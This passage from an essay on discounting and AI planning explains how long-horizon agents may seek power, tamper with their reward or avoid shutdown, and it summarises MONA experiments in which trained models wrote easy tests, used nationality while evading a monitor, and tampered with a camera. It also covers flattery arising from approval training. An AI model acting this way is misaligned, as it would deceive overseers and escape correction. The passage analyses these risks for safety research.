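where γᵢ is the principal's discount factor and γ is the joint factor of the system. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the past survives. With ρ = 1 the system is fully consistent, and with ρ = 0 every step decides for itself. In the original example, with a joint factor of 0.9 and ρ = 0.95, the weight on play drops from 1 to 0.58 after the first day. Play is then worth 0.29 and work 0.3, so the agent starts work on time.

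Pitis also tests what happens when tastes change. Over the first ten steps, the preference for immediate play gradually gives way to a preference for occasional play. This second preference has a discount factor of 0.9, and under it play earns 0.5 only if the agent hasn't played in the previous nine steps. The last column below extends the calculation to show what the rest of each plan is worth ten steps in, by the preferences people have then.

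| ρ | What the agent does | Value at the first step | Value ten steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.3 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 | 2.635 | 3.20 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 | 2.932 | 3.25 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 | 3.105 | 3.18 |
| 0.95 | Plays once, works for 23 steps, then plays every 10 | 3.163 | 3.07 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 | 3.198 | 3.00 |
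| 1 | Plays once, then works for ever | 3.200 | 3.00 |

Pitis points out that a high ρ below 1 keeps nearly all the value for the first step and still lets the agent adapt eventually. But the agent adapts slowly. Ten steps in, people would get 3.31 if the agent played at once and then every ten steps. With ρ = 0.98, they lose about 0.30 of that and wait another 41 steps for a change they already want, so that the first decision-maker loses no more than 0.002. A ρ of 0.9 divides the loss more evenly, at about 0.10 for the first step and 0.13 for the later one.

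The idea has a precedent in economics. Chichilnisky (2010), in *Sustainable development*, proposes axioms under which neither the present nor the distant future alone determines the ranking, and proves that some rankings satisfy them. Historical discounting aims at a similar balance, but does so by letting the ranking change.

### Counting later generations as principals

Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, keep a single constant discount factor for the planner but weaken the Pareto condition. Under the usual condition, the planner must prefer one plan to another whenever everybody alive today does. Feng and Ke require this only when everybody in all present and future generations agrees. If everybody alive today wanted to ruin the environment for their own benefit, the planner could still refuse, because later generations would object.

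A planner that gives weight to later generations' preferences can be more patient than any of those generations. Suppose every generation of a family has a discount factor of 0.8 per period, and the planner wants to use 0.95. It can give the first generation's preferences a weight of 1, the second's 0.15 and the third's 0.1425. Welfare in the second period then counts for 0.8 + 0.15 = 0.95, and in the third for 0.64 + 0.12 + 0.1425 = 0.9025, which is 0.95². The extra weight comes from the later generations, who don't discount their own period. A planner that wanted a factor of 0.7 would have to give the second generation a weight of −0.1, so a planner that gives every generation positive weight has to be more patient than the family.

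If many families all have the same tastes and the future is finite, a planner only has to be more patient than the least patient family. If their tastes differ, as they nearly always do, the planner has to do the family's calculation separately for each one. Feng and Ke prove that over a long enough future, the planner must then be more patient than the most patient person. They conclude that a discount rate near zero, like Stern's, is justifiable.

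That gives one person a great deal of influence, because the most patient of billions of principals determines the minimum discount factor for everybody. If that person doesn't discount at all, no factor below 1 is high enough, and the planner faces all the difficulties of an undiscounted objective. The theorem also sets only a minimum. In the family example, any factor between 0.8 and 1 is acceptable, and choosing 0.99 instead of 0.95 raises the second generation's weight from 0.15 to 0.19. Whoever chooses the planner's discount factor therefore also chooses how much later generations' preferences count.

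### When advisers recommend different rates

Chambers and Echenique (2018), in *On Multiple Discount Rates*, ask how a planner should combine conflicting recommendations. Their answer is one of three rules, depending on which axioms the planner accepts. A utilitarian rule averages the discounted totals. A "maxmin" rule judges each plan by the discount factor that gives it the lowest value. The third rule takes the lowest of several weighted averages.

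To see how much the rules can differ, suppose one adviser recommends a discount factor of 0.5 per generation and another recommends 0.9. An early plan gives the first generation 10 units of welfare and every later one 5. A steady plan gives every generation 6, and a late plan gives the first generation 2 and every later one 7. To put the plans on a common scale for maxmin, we multiply each discounted total by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. The steady plan then has a value of 6 at any discount factor.

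| Plan | Total at γ = 0.5 | Total at γ = 0.9 | Average total | Rescaled values | Worst rescaled value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 15 | 55 | 35 | 7.5 and 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Steady | 12 | 60 | 36 | 6 and 6 | 6 |
| Late | 9 | 65 | 37 | 4.5 and 6.5 | 4.5 |

The utilitarian average favours the late plan and maxmin favours the steady one. If the planner averages the rescaled values instead of the totals, the early plan scores highest, at 6.5. Rescaling multiplies the impatient adviser's figures by 0.5 and the patient adviser's by only 0.1, and the two recommendations give no basis for judging whether that is fair. In an earlier draft, Chambers and Echenique also considered ranking one plan above another only if it does better at every discount factor under consideration. This rule is hard to dispute, but it leaves all three plans unranked.

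A maxmin planner takes every adviser equally seriously, however extreme. Dong-Xuan and Bich (2024), in *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting*, soften the maxmin rule by adding a penalty to the values from advisers the planner trusts less, which makes those values less likely to be the worst. If the penalty for the factor of 0.5 is 2 units, the late plan's worst value rises to 6.5, so the planner chooses that plan. They acknowledge that a planner who follows their rule will be inconsistent over time.

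### What remains a moral choice

Pitis leaves the joint discount factor undetermined and calls the choice a normative question. Designers could, for example, use the highest factor among the principals or whatever factor keeps the weights adding up to 1. The choice doesn't affect decisions in a fully consistent system, because it only rescales all the weights together. It can change decisions under historical discounting, because the system mixes the rescaled old weights with fresh ones. In the original work-and-play example with ρ = 0.5, a joint factor of 0.9 makes the weight on play settle at about 0.69. Play is then worth 0.35 and work 0.3, so the agent never works. With a joint factor of 0.5, the weight on work rises to 1.4 and then to 1.76, so the agent plays twice and works from then on.

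Pitis also raises the possibility of an "objective" time preference that designers could apply to every principal. The impossibility result would then no longer apply, because everyone would have the same discount factor. The case for δ = 0 is an argument that an objective rate exists for other people's welfare, but using it would overrule principals who disagree.

How serious that is depends on whether their discounting expresses impatience about their own lives or a belief that later people should count for less. In another of Millner and Heal's examples, a nation discovers enough oil to last for generations, and its citizens disagree about how fast to extract it. The approach Millner and Heal call ethically "pure" uses each citizen's private discount factor only within that citizen's lifetime. It sets the weights on different generations separately, ignoring citizens' opinions about how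 much later generations matter. Millner and Heal doubt that living people would give up those opinions, and expect each generation to reach its own compromise, which would bring back the reversals.

An AI system could at least separate the two kinds of discounting. It could let Alice have her share of the household budget early and Bob have his late without giving less weight to people born in 2150. Much of the disagreement would then no longer affect the discount factor between generations. The remaining dispute would be a moral one, and averaging the principals' answers would show designers what people think, but not whether they are right. Brody and Hughston reach a similar view about public projects. They regard it as an open question whether aggregation alone can justify giving the distant future more weight, and suspect that a society ultimately has to decide to do so.

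## Are agents with long horizons safe, and can short-horizon agents serve later people?

Suppose the people an AI system serves agree to give later generations nearly full weight, and its designers set the discount factor γ close to 1. The system will then give up benefits today for more lasting ones, as intended. But it will also highly value anything else whose benefits come slowly and last a long time, including long-term control over its surroundings.

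### What a patient agent will pay for

Suppose an agent can pay a cost c now to gain g at every later step. The gains are worth γg + γ²g + γ³g + …, so paying is worthwhile if

γg/(1 − γ) > c, or equivalently γ > c/(c + g).

With c = 1 and g = 0.01, the threshold γ is about 0.990. If each step is a year, that is a discount rate of 1% a year, equal to the investment's yearly return. The gains are worth only 0.19 at γ = 0.95, so the agent declines, but almost 10 at γ = 0.999, so it invests.

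Suppose each year of civilisation is worth 1 unit, and there is a one-off 1% chance that a disaster will end it next year. Preventing the disaster would mean giving up a whole year's welfare, but would raise expected welfare by 0.01 in every later year. A planner should make this trade if its γ is above 0.990. The same threshold applies to an agent that could give up a year's reward to gain permanent control of a power station and collect an extra 0.01 a year from then on, so no value of γ makes an agent accept the first trade and refuse the second.

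The same is true of being switched off. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step, and at each step there is a 1% chance that people shut it down for good.

| γ | Value with the shutdown risk | Value without it | Gain from removing the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 100 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 91.0 | 1,000 | 909 |

A planner that can change the risk of human extinction does this calculation for civilisation instead of for the agent, and in that case the result is welcome.

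The reward distinguishes the good investment from the bad one. If the reward also counts people's loss of control as a harm of 0.02 a year, taking over the power station yields −0.01 a year, and a higher γ makes it less attractive. But a higher γ also magnifies mistakes in the reward. If a faulty measure of welfare overstates the benefit of some action by 0.01 a year, the error adds 0.09 to the action's value for an agent with γ = 0.9 and almost 10 for one with γ = 0.999. A patient agent therefore needs a much more accurate reward than an impatient one, and nobody knows how to write down everything that people care about.

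### The proposal to ban long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". These are algorithms designed to prefer whichever plan they expect to best serve a given goal over a long time horizon. The group includes Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI.

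Michael Cohen explained the reasoning in an interview with the Center for AI Policy. Reward reaches an agent through some physical process, such as a sensor or a person entering a score. In the agent's experience, doing the task well and getting a high recorded number have always gone together, so it can't rule out that only the number counts. A capable agent would test this if it had little to lose by experimenting. If it could then take control of the process, it would set its reward to the maximum. After that, it could raise its expected total only by making human interruption less likely, and that likelihood never quite reaches zero.

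For this claim, Cohen assumes that the agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about the world, and that it gathers information whenever the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The agent must not rule out in advance that interfering with its reward would benefit it, and experimenting must not have large drawbacks. The agent must also have some course of action that would succeed. Cohen makes the claim about one class of agents and does not forecast how likely anyone is to build them.

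The last assumption is the easiest to doubt for any particular system. A program that sets monthly releases from a reservoir has no means of taking over anything, however long its horizon. The horizon matters because an interrupted agent loses only the reward it would have collected afterwards, and an agent with a short horizon gives most of that reward little weight. In the shutdown example, removing the 1% risk is worth less than one step's reward at γ = 0.9, but 909 steps' reward at γ = 0.999.

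Cohen and colleagues also think that testing is unlikely to reveal the danger. A test that gives a very capable agent a real opportunity to escape control is itself unsafe. If the test only appears to give one, the agent may recognise this and behave well. Cohen adds that years of successful tests on weaker agents would provide no evidence about agents that can tell when they are being tested. Even if passing such tests can't justify continuing a project, failing one still reveals something important and can justify stopping it.

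The ban would come with mandatory reporting and strict controls on the resources needed to build these agents. Cohen accepts that some long-term planning agents would be harmless and even "magnificent", and would relax the rules once researchers could verify which ones. Until then, the proposal would prohibit a highly capable planner with γ near 1, even if its designers only wanted to be fair to later people.

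Regulators would also need a way to decide which systems are too capable. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, notes that Cohen and colleagues suggest only one specific measure, the amount of computation used in training, and that this misses agents that gain much of their ability from computation while they run. Osogami would limit the number of actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. Regulators could allow T actions in a row if sequences of up to T − 1 have proved to have very low risk.

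The number of actions a system takes is a poor guide to how far their consequences reach. A system that issues a 50-year plan for a reservoir has taken only one action. Osogami assumes that people can easily spot a harmful individual action, but that assumption is much less likely to hold when the harm takes decades to appear.

Agents are running for longer. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes one that worked for ten days to reproduce a published research result and referred about two dozen questions to a human. Its trained network didn't change during the run, but the notes it wrote early on affected what it did later. A long run doesn't imply a long-horizon objective, and ten days is far shorter than a generation, but long runs do make harm harder to trace. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that small early errors can grow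 into serious failures much later, and that the usual measures of success don't penalise an agent for taking unnecessary risks along the way.

### What the theorems about power prove

Cohen's argument is informal, but there is also a mathematical theory of when control is useful to an agent. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define an agent's power in a state s as its average ability to achieve goals from there. For each possible reward function R, they take the value V* of the best policy from s, leave out the reward for s itself, and average the result over reward functions:

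POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

The factor in square brackets converts a discounted total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 0.5, because the agent can only get that state's reward, which averages 0.5. If the agent can instead move immediately from a state to any of nine permanent ones, that state has a power of 0.9, the average of the highest of nine draws.

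Shutdown is usually a permanent state in such models. Suppose an agent can either be shut down or carry on and choose among nine other permanent states. Under the average-reward criterion, only the final state matters. If ten different rewards are assigned to the ten final states, shutdown gets the highest reward in a tenth of the possible arrangements, so the best policy avoids it in the other nine-tenths. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, for any reward function and any permanent state, ending up elsewhere is optimal under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as ending up in that state.

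With discounting, the distance to the other options matters. If rewards are random as before, and the agent must pass through a chain of k states before it reaches the nine options, the chance that shutdown is the best choice is 0.5 − 0.4γᵏ.

| Steps to the other options | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ approaching 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 14% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 50 | 50% | 49.8% | 26% | 12% | 10% |

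A short horizon therefore gives little protection when the options are close. When the options are far away, an impatient agent barely values keeping them, so only a patient agent has much reason to avoid shutdown.

Turner and colleagues prove their most widely applicable results on power-seeking for the average-reward criterion, which is one of the main ways to define an objective without discounting. This is awkward for anyone who wants an AI to treat generations equally. For γ just below 1, Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

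The theorems also apply only to finite decision processes in which the agent sees the whole state and follows an optimal policy, and they require a symmetry in which the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one. "Most" means most rearrangements of a reward function, counted equally, whereas designers choose rewards with some care. Even within the theory, more power isn't always better. In one small example, the action that leads to more power is best for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest. Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

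Turner has since become more critical of the approach, and on the website turntrout calls the focus on optimal policies misleading for thinking about AI alignment. Turner prefers a later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which drops optimality and considers only whether changing a system's target can redirect its behaviour. If a system can be pointed at many outcomes, and most of them require it to keep running, then most targets will lead it to keep running. This argument covers a much wider range of decision-making, including some that is learned. But *The Veto Variable* (2026), which reviews these results, still treats it as an open question whether today's most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a loss at all.

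Philosophers have worked on the same gap over the past two years. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a more general account of when power is useful, and argues that such results are more likely to predict what agents do if they have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that are often confused: that power would help agents with many different goals, that such agents will probably pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control if they succeed. Thorstad accepts that money would serve many of a person's goals, but notes that most people would not rob a bank for it because they also care about other people and the law.

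If an agent's objective gives enough weight to what people lose, a longer horizon strengthens its reasons for restraint, as with the harm of 0.02 a year in the power station example. Thorstad is right that the theorems don't show that this weight will be missing. *Instrumental succession* adds that current language models have no single final goal of the kind the classic arguments assume.

Thorstad's positive evidence is weaker. The language model GPT-4o refused when asked whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer about a plan is limited evidence of how it will behave after training that rewards it for doing something else. Research on short horizons has already produced experiments on that question.

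### Short horizons with a far-sighted overseer

In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to keep the benefits of foresight without giving the agent a long-horizon objective. They want to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They target the multi-step kind, in which an early action earns little by itself but sets up an undeserved reward later.

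The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards don't enter the sum, so γ is 0. The formula closely resembles the bonus that Cheng and colleagues used to make up for a low discount factor, but in MONA, approval deliberately includes only the consequences that the overseer can foresee and understand.

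Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present state, its immediate reward and the approval it receives. The MONA agent still has a reason to seek undeserved approval for a single action, but no reason to act now in order to win undeserved approval later.

They tested this in three settings, giving ordinary training and MONA the same rewards. In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote test cases for a programming problem and then code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, and its code scored well on those but badly on a proper set of tests it never saw. MONA produced better code, though its measured reward was lower.

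The second setting was a simulated loan office. The same model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of it, and then approved or rejected the loan from the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent rarely triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, so it had been using that information. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without nationality, and the change did not affect its performance.

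These results bear on Thorstad's argument because they show that moral understanding doesn't protect a model from a flawed reward. A language model can explain why basing loans on nationality is unfair, but this one still learned to do it when its training rewarded the result. This behavior falls far short of disempowering humanity, and the researchers designed the settings to bring the problem out.

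The third setting was a small grid world in which an agent was meant to push one block into a hole, after which a camera would end the task. The agent could collect the reward for a second block by interfering with the camera. The researchers could vary the agent's horizon in this setting. When the approval was good, a completely short-sighted agent did the task properly, while agents with longer horizons learned to cheat. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents with very short horizons failed and an intermediate horizon worked best.

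For these intermediate cases, Farquhar and colleagues count rewards for M steps and then add approval for the state the agent has reached. They point out that this cut-off stops rewards beyond M from influencing the sum, which a discount factor can't do. At γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps away keeps only 0.5% of its weight, but a reward of 1,000 is then still worth 5 units today. A low γ is therefore not a reliable safeguard against plans with a very large payoff, which could include gaining lasting control.

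Short-sightedness reduces performance. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players with the help of a move that experts at first took for a mistake. An overseer would not have approved that move in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking they thought people could still detect and correct. They proposed it for systems whose strategies people can no longer judge.

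The results also depend critically on how designers produce the approval. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model went on to make the decision, and the agent again used nationality. At the extreme, an overseer who waits for the real outcome and scores the action by it has recreated ordinary training. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reproduced the grid world to study this dependence, which the original paper had left open.

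### Can approval protect later people?

In the reservoir example, draining gives the present generation 5 units more than sharing and leaves the third generation 6 units worse off. A MONA system receives the 5-unit gain as immediate reward, but the 6-unit loss affects its training only through the overseer's approval. It will share the water only if that approval reflects at least five-sixths of the later loss. The approval will fall short if the overseer discounts later welfare by more than about 0.3% a year, or doesn't discount at all but thinks there is only an 80% chance that the third generation will need the water.

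The system therefore inherits the overseer's time preference and ignorance about the future. In the grid world, a longer horizon could make up for poor approval. For the reservoir, the horizon would have to extend 60 years, to the third generation, and the agent would no longer be short-sighted in any useful sense.

MONA's ban on using real outcomes is less of a disadvantage here than elsewhere, because nobody can wait 60 years to find out whether an action deserved its reward. Any training method has to rely on forecasts for the third generation. But the long wait also means that overseers can correct wrong forecasts only with evidence from history and from other people's reservoirs.

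Without approval based on long-term effects, a short-horizon agent offers later people nothing. The investment threshold also applies in reverse, to damage. An agent that can gain 1 now by causing a loss of 0.01 at every later step will do so if γ is below 0.990. At γ = 0, it will do so however large the later loss is. The agent does not aim to harm people after its cut-off, but it has no reason of its own to avoid harming them.

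In Cohen's "boxed myopic" design, the agent works with a person in a sealed room and cares only about its reward in the current episode, which ends before the door opens. It may understand how its advice will affect the world, but it gains nothing from those effects, so it has no reason to take over anything outside. For the same reason, a plan that ruins an aquifer in 2090 and a plan that preserves it are equally good to the agent if the person in the room likes them equally. Cohen mentions another drawback, that such a system can't take part in the economy at high speed.

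Language models already show the effects of training on immediate approval. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI and well-being, describes how developers train assistants on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. Raters decide on the spot, so training favours answers that are pleasant to read, including flattery and agreement with what the user already believes. Suppose a flattering answer makes someone 1 unit better off today but leaves them 0.01 units worse off on every later day, because they make worse decisions or come to depend on the assistant. After 100 days the answer has done more harm than good, but the rating reflects only the first day.

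Tests that cover a single session miss this kind of harm too. Anderson and colleagues report evidence that people readily take personal advice from AI assistants without becoming better off, and that flattering models make users more dependent and less inclined to help others. Companies have little commercial reason to correct this, since they often earn more when people keep talking to the assistant. Anderson and colleagues ask providers to offer at least one optional mode that they train and evaluate for long-term well-being, using delayed measures such as regret and progress towards a person's goals.

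This remedy conflicts with MONA. If an assistant's reward depends on how little regret a user reports six months later, the assistant has a six-month horizon and a reason to influence the report. It could do that by improving the user's life, but also in other ways. It would be safer for researchers to study long-term outcomes separately and use the findings to teach raters what good advice looks like, so that no assistant's reward depends on what its own users say later. Some of the problem would remain. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a sufficiently good predictor may rate an action highly because it will lead to a high score, without detecting that the score is undeserved.

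All of this concerns people who are alive and can answer questions six months from now. Later generations can't rate a response or report regret. Anderson and colleagues note that current training leaves out even living third parties, because it measures the satisfaction of one user at a time. If training on short-horizon approval serves the user badly, it will probably serve the user's grandchildren even worse.

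### Limits, legacies and institutions

Designers can protect later people without relying on the agent's patience, for example by forbidding certain irreversible changes. If a rule sets a minimum water level that leaves enough for the third generation, even a system with γ = 0 will share the water, because draining it is no longer an option. The system doesn't have to forecast anybody's welfare in 60 years, and it has no stake in the future that might give it a reason to seek control. However, whoever sets the minimum level is deciding how much the third generation should get.

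Researchers have looked for more general limits that don't require designers to foresee every possible harm. Some penalise an agent for making states of the world unreachable. Another, based on "attainable utility", is meant to preserve the ability to achieve goals other than the one the agent was given. Osogami points out that both work only in fairly simple settings such as grid worlds, because they require knowledge of the state of the environment. This is a strong objection to using them as a general safeguard for an agent that acts throughout the economy, but a much weaker one to using them for a particular resource that people can measure, such as the level of an aquifer or the amount of carbon in the atmosphere.

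A general penalty on irreversible change has other problems. It would penalize eradicating a disease or preventing an extinction, since both are irreversible. If the penalty compares the agent's actions with doing nothing, it also gives the agent no reason to repair damage already under way. It also matters whose options the rule protects. If only the agent can release water from a full reservoir, keeping it full preserves the agent's options but does nothing for people in the third generation.

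Designers can also reward the agent for what it leaves behind, as with the short-horizon reservoir planner described earlier or the M-step version of MONA. Unlike a limit, this gives the agent a positive reason to improve what later people inherit. But an agent with a 30-year horizon also has 30 years to make the final state look better than it is, and it can neglect the many things the valuation leaves out. It could hand over a reservoir full of polluted water if the designers measured only the water level. Shorter periods with frequent valuations reduce this opportunity but rely more on the valuer's foresight.

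Designers can also leave the long-term choices to people. A legislature or a water authority could set each decade's allowance, and a short-horizon system could decide how to use it from month to month. The system's discount factor would then affect only how well the present generation uses its share. This arrangement fits Cohen's proposal because nobody has to build a capable agent with a long-horizon goal. It also leaves the long-term decision with an institution that can revise it.

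Institutions also have weaknesses. The British Treasury doesn't count effects beyond 125 years, and American agencies went from a 2% discount rate back to 3% and 7% within about a year. A water authority that discounted welfare at 3% would choose to drain the reservoir even without an AI. It would also depend on forecasts, increasingly from AI systems. If a system is rewarded for winning the authority's approval, that reward encourages persuasive forecasts, and nobody can check a 60-year forecast in time to correct the system that made it. The authority could at least reward forecasts for accuracy over periods short enough to check, ask several independent systems, and refuse any plan whose benefits it can't understand.

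That last rule would sometimes lose something valuable. A patient and very capable planner might find a plan that no human overseer would have approved, but that would give all three generations more water or halve the risk of extinction. How much that loss matters depends on how long people can wait. They can usually still enlarge the reservoir in 20 years, when researchers may know how to verify such a planner. The case for accepting a longer horizon is strongest for risks that leave no time to wait, such as a disaster that would happen next year.

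## What time preferences do language models show?

Designers choose the discount factor of a planning system, but nobody chooses how a chatbot weighs a benefit in 2030 against one in 2130. Developers mostly train language models with γ = 1, on episodes that end when the model finishes its answer or task. People ask these models about pensions, public budgets and climate policy, where the best advice depends on how much later benefits count. Researchers have tried to infer the models' time preferences from their choices, mostly about money.

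### Why training doesn't settle the matter

The length of a training episode determines which consequences can earn reward, but not what a model will favour in situations that never came up in training. Suppose two models answer mathematics questions equally well, but if asked to divide a budget between this decade and the next century, one would spend everything now and the other would save half. Training on mathematics rewards them equally, so it can't favour either one. The difference comes from something else, such as the text they learned from earlier.

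*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a preference that no reward produced. The researchers trained a language model, Kimi-K2.6, on 4,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In one version, the helper's body language suggested a dislike of spreadsheets, although the helper never mentioned it and gave good advice about them. When the model then had to choose between working on a spreadsheet and comforting somebody, it chose the spreadsheet 16% of the time, compared with 66% after stories in which the helper seemed to enjoy spreadsheets. The training had no discount factor, because the model only learned to reproduce the stories.

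A model could also reason about what happens after an episode ends, such as how its answers in training will shape later versions of itself. These effects add nothing to the current episode's reward. But if such reasoning led the model to give the rewarded answer, training wouldn't remove the reasoning and might strengthen it.

Training on short episodes offers less protection against long-term schemes than it seems to. A method such as MONA is valuable because it removes the reward for such schemes, but it can't guarantee that the trained model never considers anything beyond the training horizon.

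### Interest rates and discount curves

The most careful measurements come from Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*. They asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger amount after one month, six months, one year or five years. For the one-year delay, they tried every whole-dollar amount from $101 to $120. They repeated each question 20 times and swapped the order of the options in half the repetitions.

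An adviser who applies an interest rate of 5% a year should take the $100 now if next year's offer is below about $105, and wait if it is above. Fish and colleagues looked for the rate that best fit each model's choices. They also gave each model a reliability score, which is 1 if a single rate fits its choices perfectly and falls as the fit worsens.

The best-fitting discount rates ran from 3.8% a year for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 14 of the 16 were below 8%. Reliability ranged from 0.75 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.98 for GPT-5 and tended to be higher in newer models. When the researchers specified a rate, the models they retested applied it correctly at least 94% of the time. The researchers also tried 36 different user names on six models, which made almost no difference. These models date from 2024 or 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

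In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied how language models discount money over different delays. They offered models $1,000 now or between half and 30 times as much after 1 to 60 months, and estimated the later amount that a model valued as highly as $1,000 now. If that amount is $2,000, the model values money at that date half as much as money now. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better. Mazeika and colleagues excluded models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve, so the finding doesn't cover those models.

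They infer that these models place considerable weight on the long run, because a hyperbola flattens out as the delay grows. However, the data stop at five years, and the two curves differ most after that. If money five years away keeps a quarter of its value, a hyperbola through that point leaves about 1.6% after a century, while an exponential leaves less than a trillionth. Choices within the first five years can't show which curve describes how a model would treat the next century.

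Fish and colleagues, who also tested GPT-4o, point out that a model may be allowing for a fixed cost of waiting, such as the bother of keeping track of a payment. Their results suggest that this may instead explain GPT-4o's apparent impatience over short delays. The table compares GPT-4o's implied rates with a hyperbola that matches its one-month rate, and with a constant rate of 5.7% a year plus a fixed cost of 60 cents.

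| Delay | GPT-4o's implied yearly rate | Hyperbola | 5.7% plus 60 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12.7% | 12.7% | 12.8% |
| 6 months | 6.4% | 12.4% | 6.9% |
| 1 year | 5.7% | 12.0% | 6.3% |
| 5 years | 6.0% | 9.9% | 5.8% |

The fixed cost fits much better. Gemini 3 Pro Preview cited such a cost when it once chose $100 now over $105 in a month, writing that the mental load of waiting outweighed the extra $5. Mazeika and colleagues used larger sums and different wording, so a hyperbola may still describe the answers to their questions. A fixed cost of 60 cents is irrelevant to a decision about a reservoir, and high discount rates over one month are weak evidence of how a model would weigh distant benefits.

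### Patient on one test, impatient on another

Psychologists often measure people's patience with a questionnaire of 27 choices, such as $54 today or $55 in 117 days. They score it with a hyperbolic formula in which a reward delayed by t days keeps 1/(1 + kt) of its value, so a higher k means less patience. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave this questionnaire to several models. The small open model Qwen3-4B had a k of 0.0025, while the larger Qwen3-8B, a Claude model and a Gemini model each had a k of 0.0016. In an earlier study of people, k was 0.013 for ordinary adults and 0.025 for patients addicted to heroin. By this measure, the models were five to eight times as patient as ordinary adults.

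The same researchers then used a more demanding test on the two Qwen models. For each of the 27 questions, they raised or lowered the later payment, up to 20 times the immediate payment, until the model's choice changed. Qwen3-4B switched on 26 questions, and its median k was 0.018, which makes it less patient than the human controls. To compare all these results, the next table converts them into the payment in six months that would be worth as much as $100 today.

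| Respondent | Test | Payment in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Heroin patients | Questionnaire | $550 |
| Qwen3-4B | Switching points (median) | $424 |
| Human controls | Questionnaire | $334 |
| Qwen3-4B | Questionnaire | $145 |
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | Questionnaire | $129 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | *EconEvals* | $106 |
| GPT-5 | *EconEvals* | $103 |

For Qwen3-4B, the choice of test matters more than whether the respondent is a model or a person. The questionnaire yields a best-fitting k for any set of 27 answers, even from a respondent with no stable preference. Searching for switching points reveals the instability. When Qwen3-4B reasoned in writing before it answered, only 10 questions had a switching point. In one of the others, it preferred $31 today to $620 in a week because it would have immediate access to the money. Qwen3-8B, playing a heroin user, chose $54 in 117 days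 over $54 today and described this as practice in impulse control.

The gap between $129 and the figures from *EconEvals* probably has more to do with the questions. *EconEvals* asked each model to choose on a user's behalf and explain its decision, which invites a comparison with interest rates. The questionnaire asks for a direct answer and was designed for people, who usually demand far more for waiting. *EconEvals* also never offered more than $115 for the six-month delay, so it couldn't have recorded a switching point of $129.

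Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that some models don't respond to delay in a normal way at all. They offered open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters a choice between a smaller payment soon and a larger one up to 180 days later. They then fitted the formula

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁d + b₂p),

where d is the delay, p is the extra payment as a percentage, and σ converts any number into a probability. For a normal discounter, b₁ is negative and b₂ is positive, so a longer delay requires a larger extra payment. In Qwen3-4B the relationship ran the other way, and longer delays required less compensation. Most of the other models didn't show the normal pattern either. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception, although the payments it required changed when the researchers switched its written reasoning on or off.

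These results don't necessarily contradict *EconEvals*, because most of the models are much smaller than the ones it tested. The questions also measure impatience better than patience. In the first of Tak and colleagues' two sets of questions, 39 of the 42 pairs of amounts offer a return of about 12% a year or more, even at the longest delay. A model with a discount rate of 5% would choose to wait in almost every case, so its fitted coefficients would depend on a few stray answers. The test can identify strong impatience or confusion, but it can't distinguish a patient model with a rate of 1% from one with a rate of 5%.

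### Do the choices make sense?

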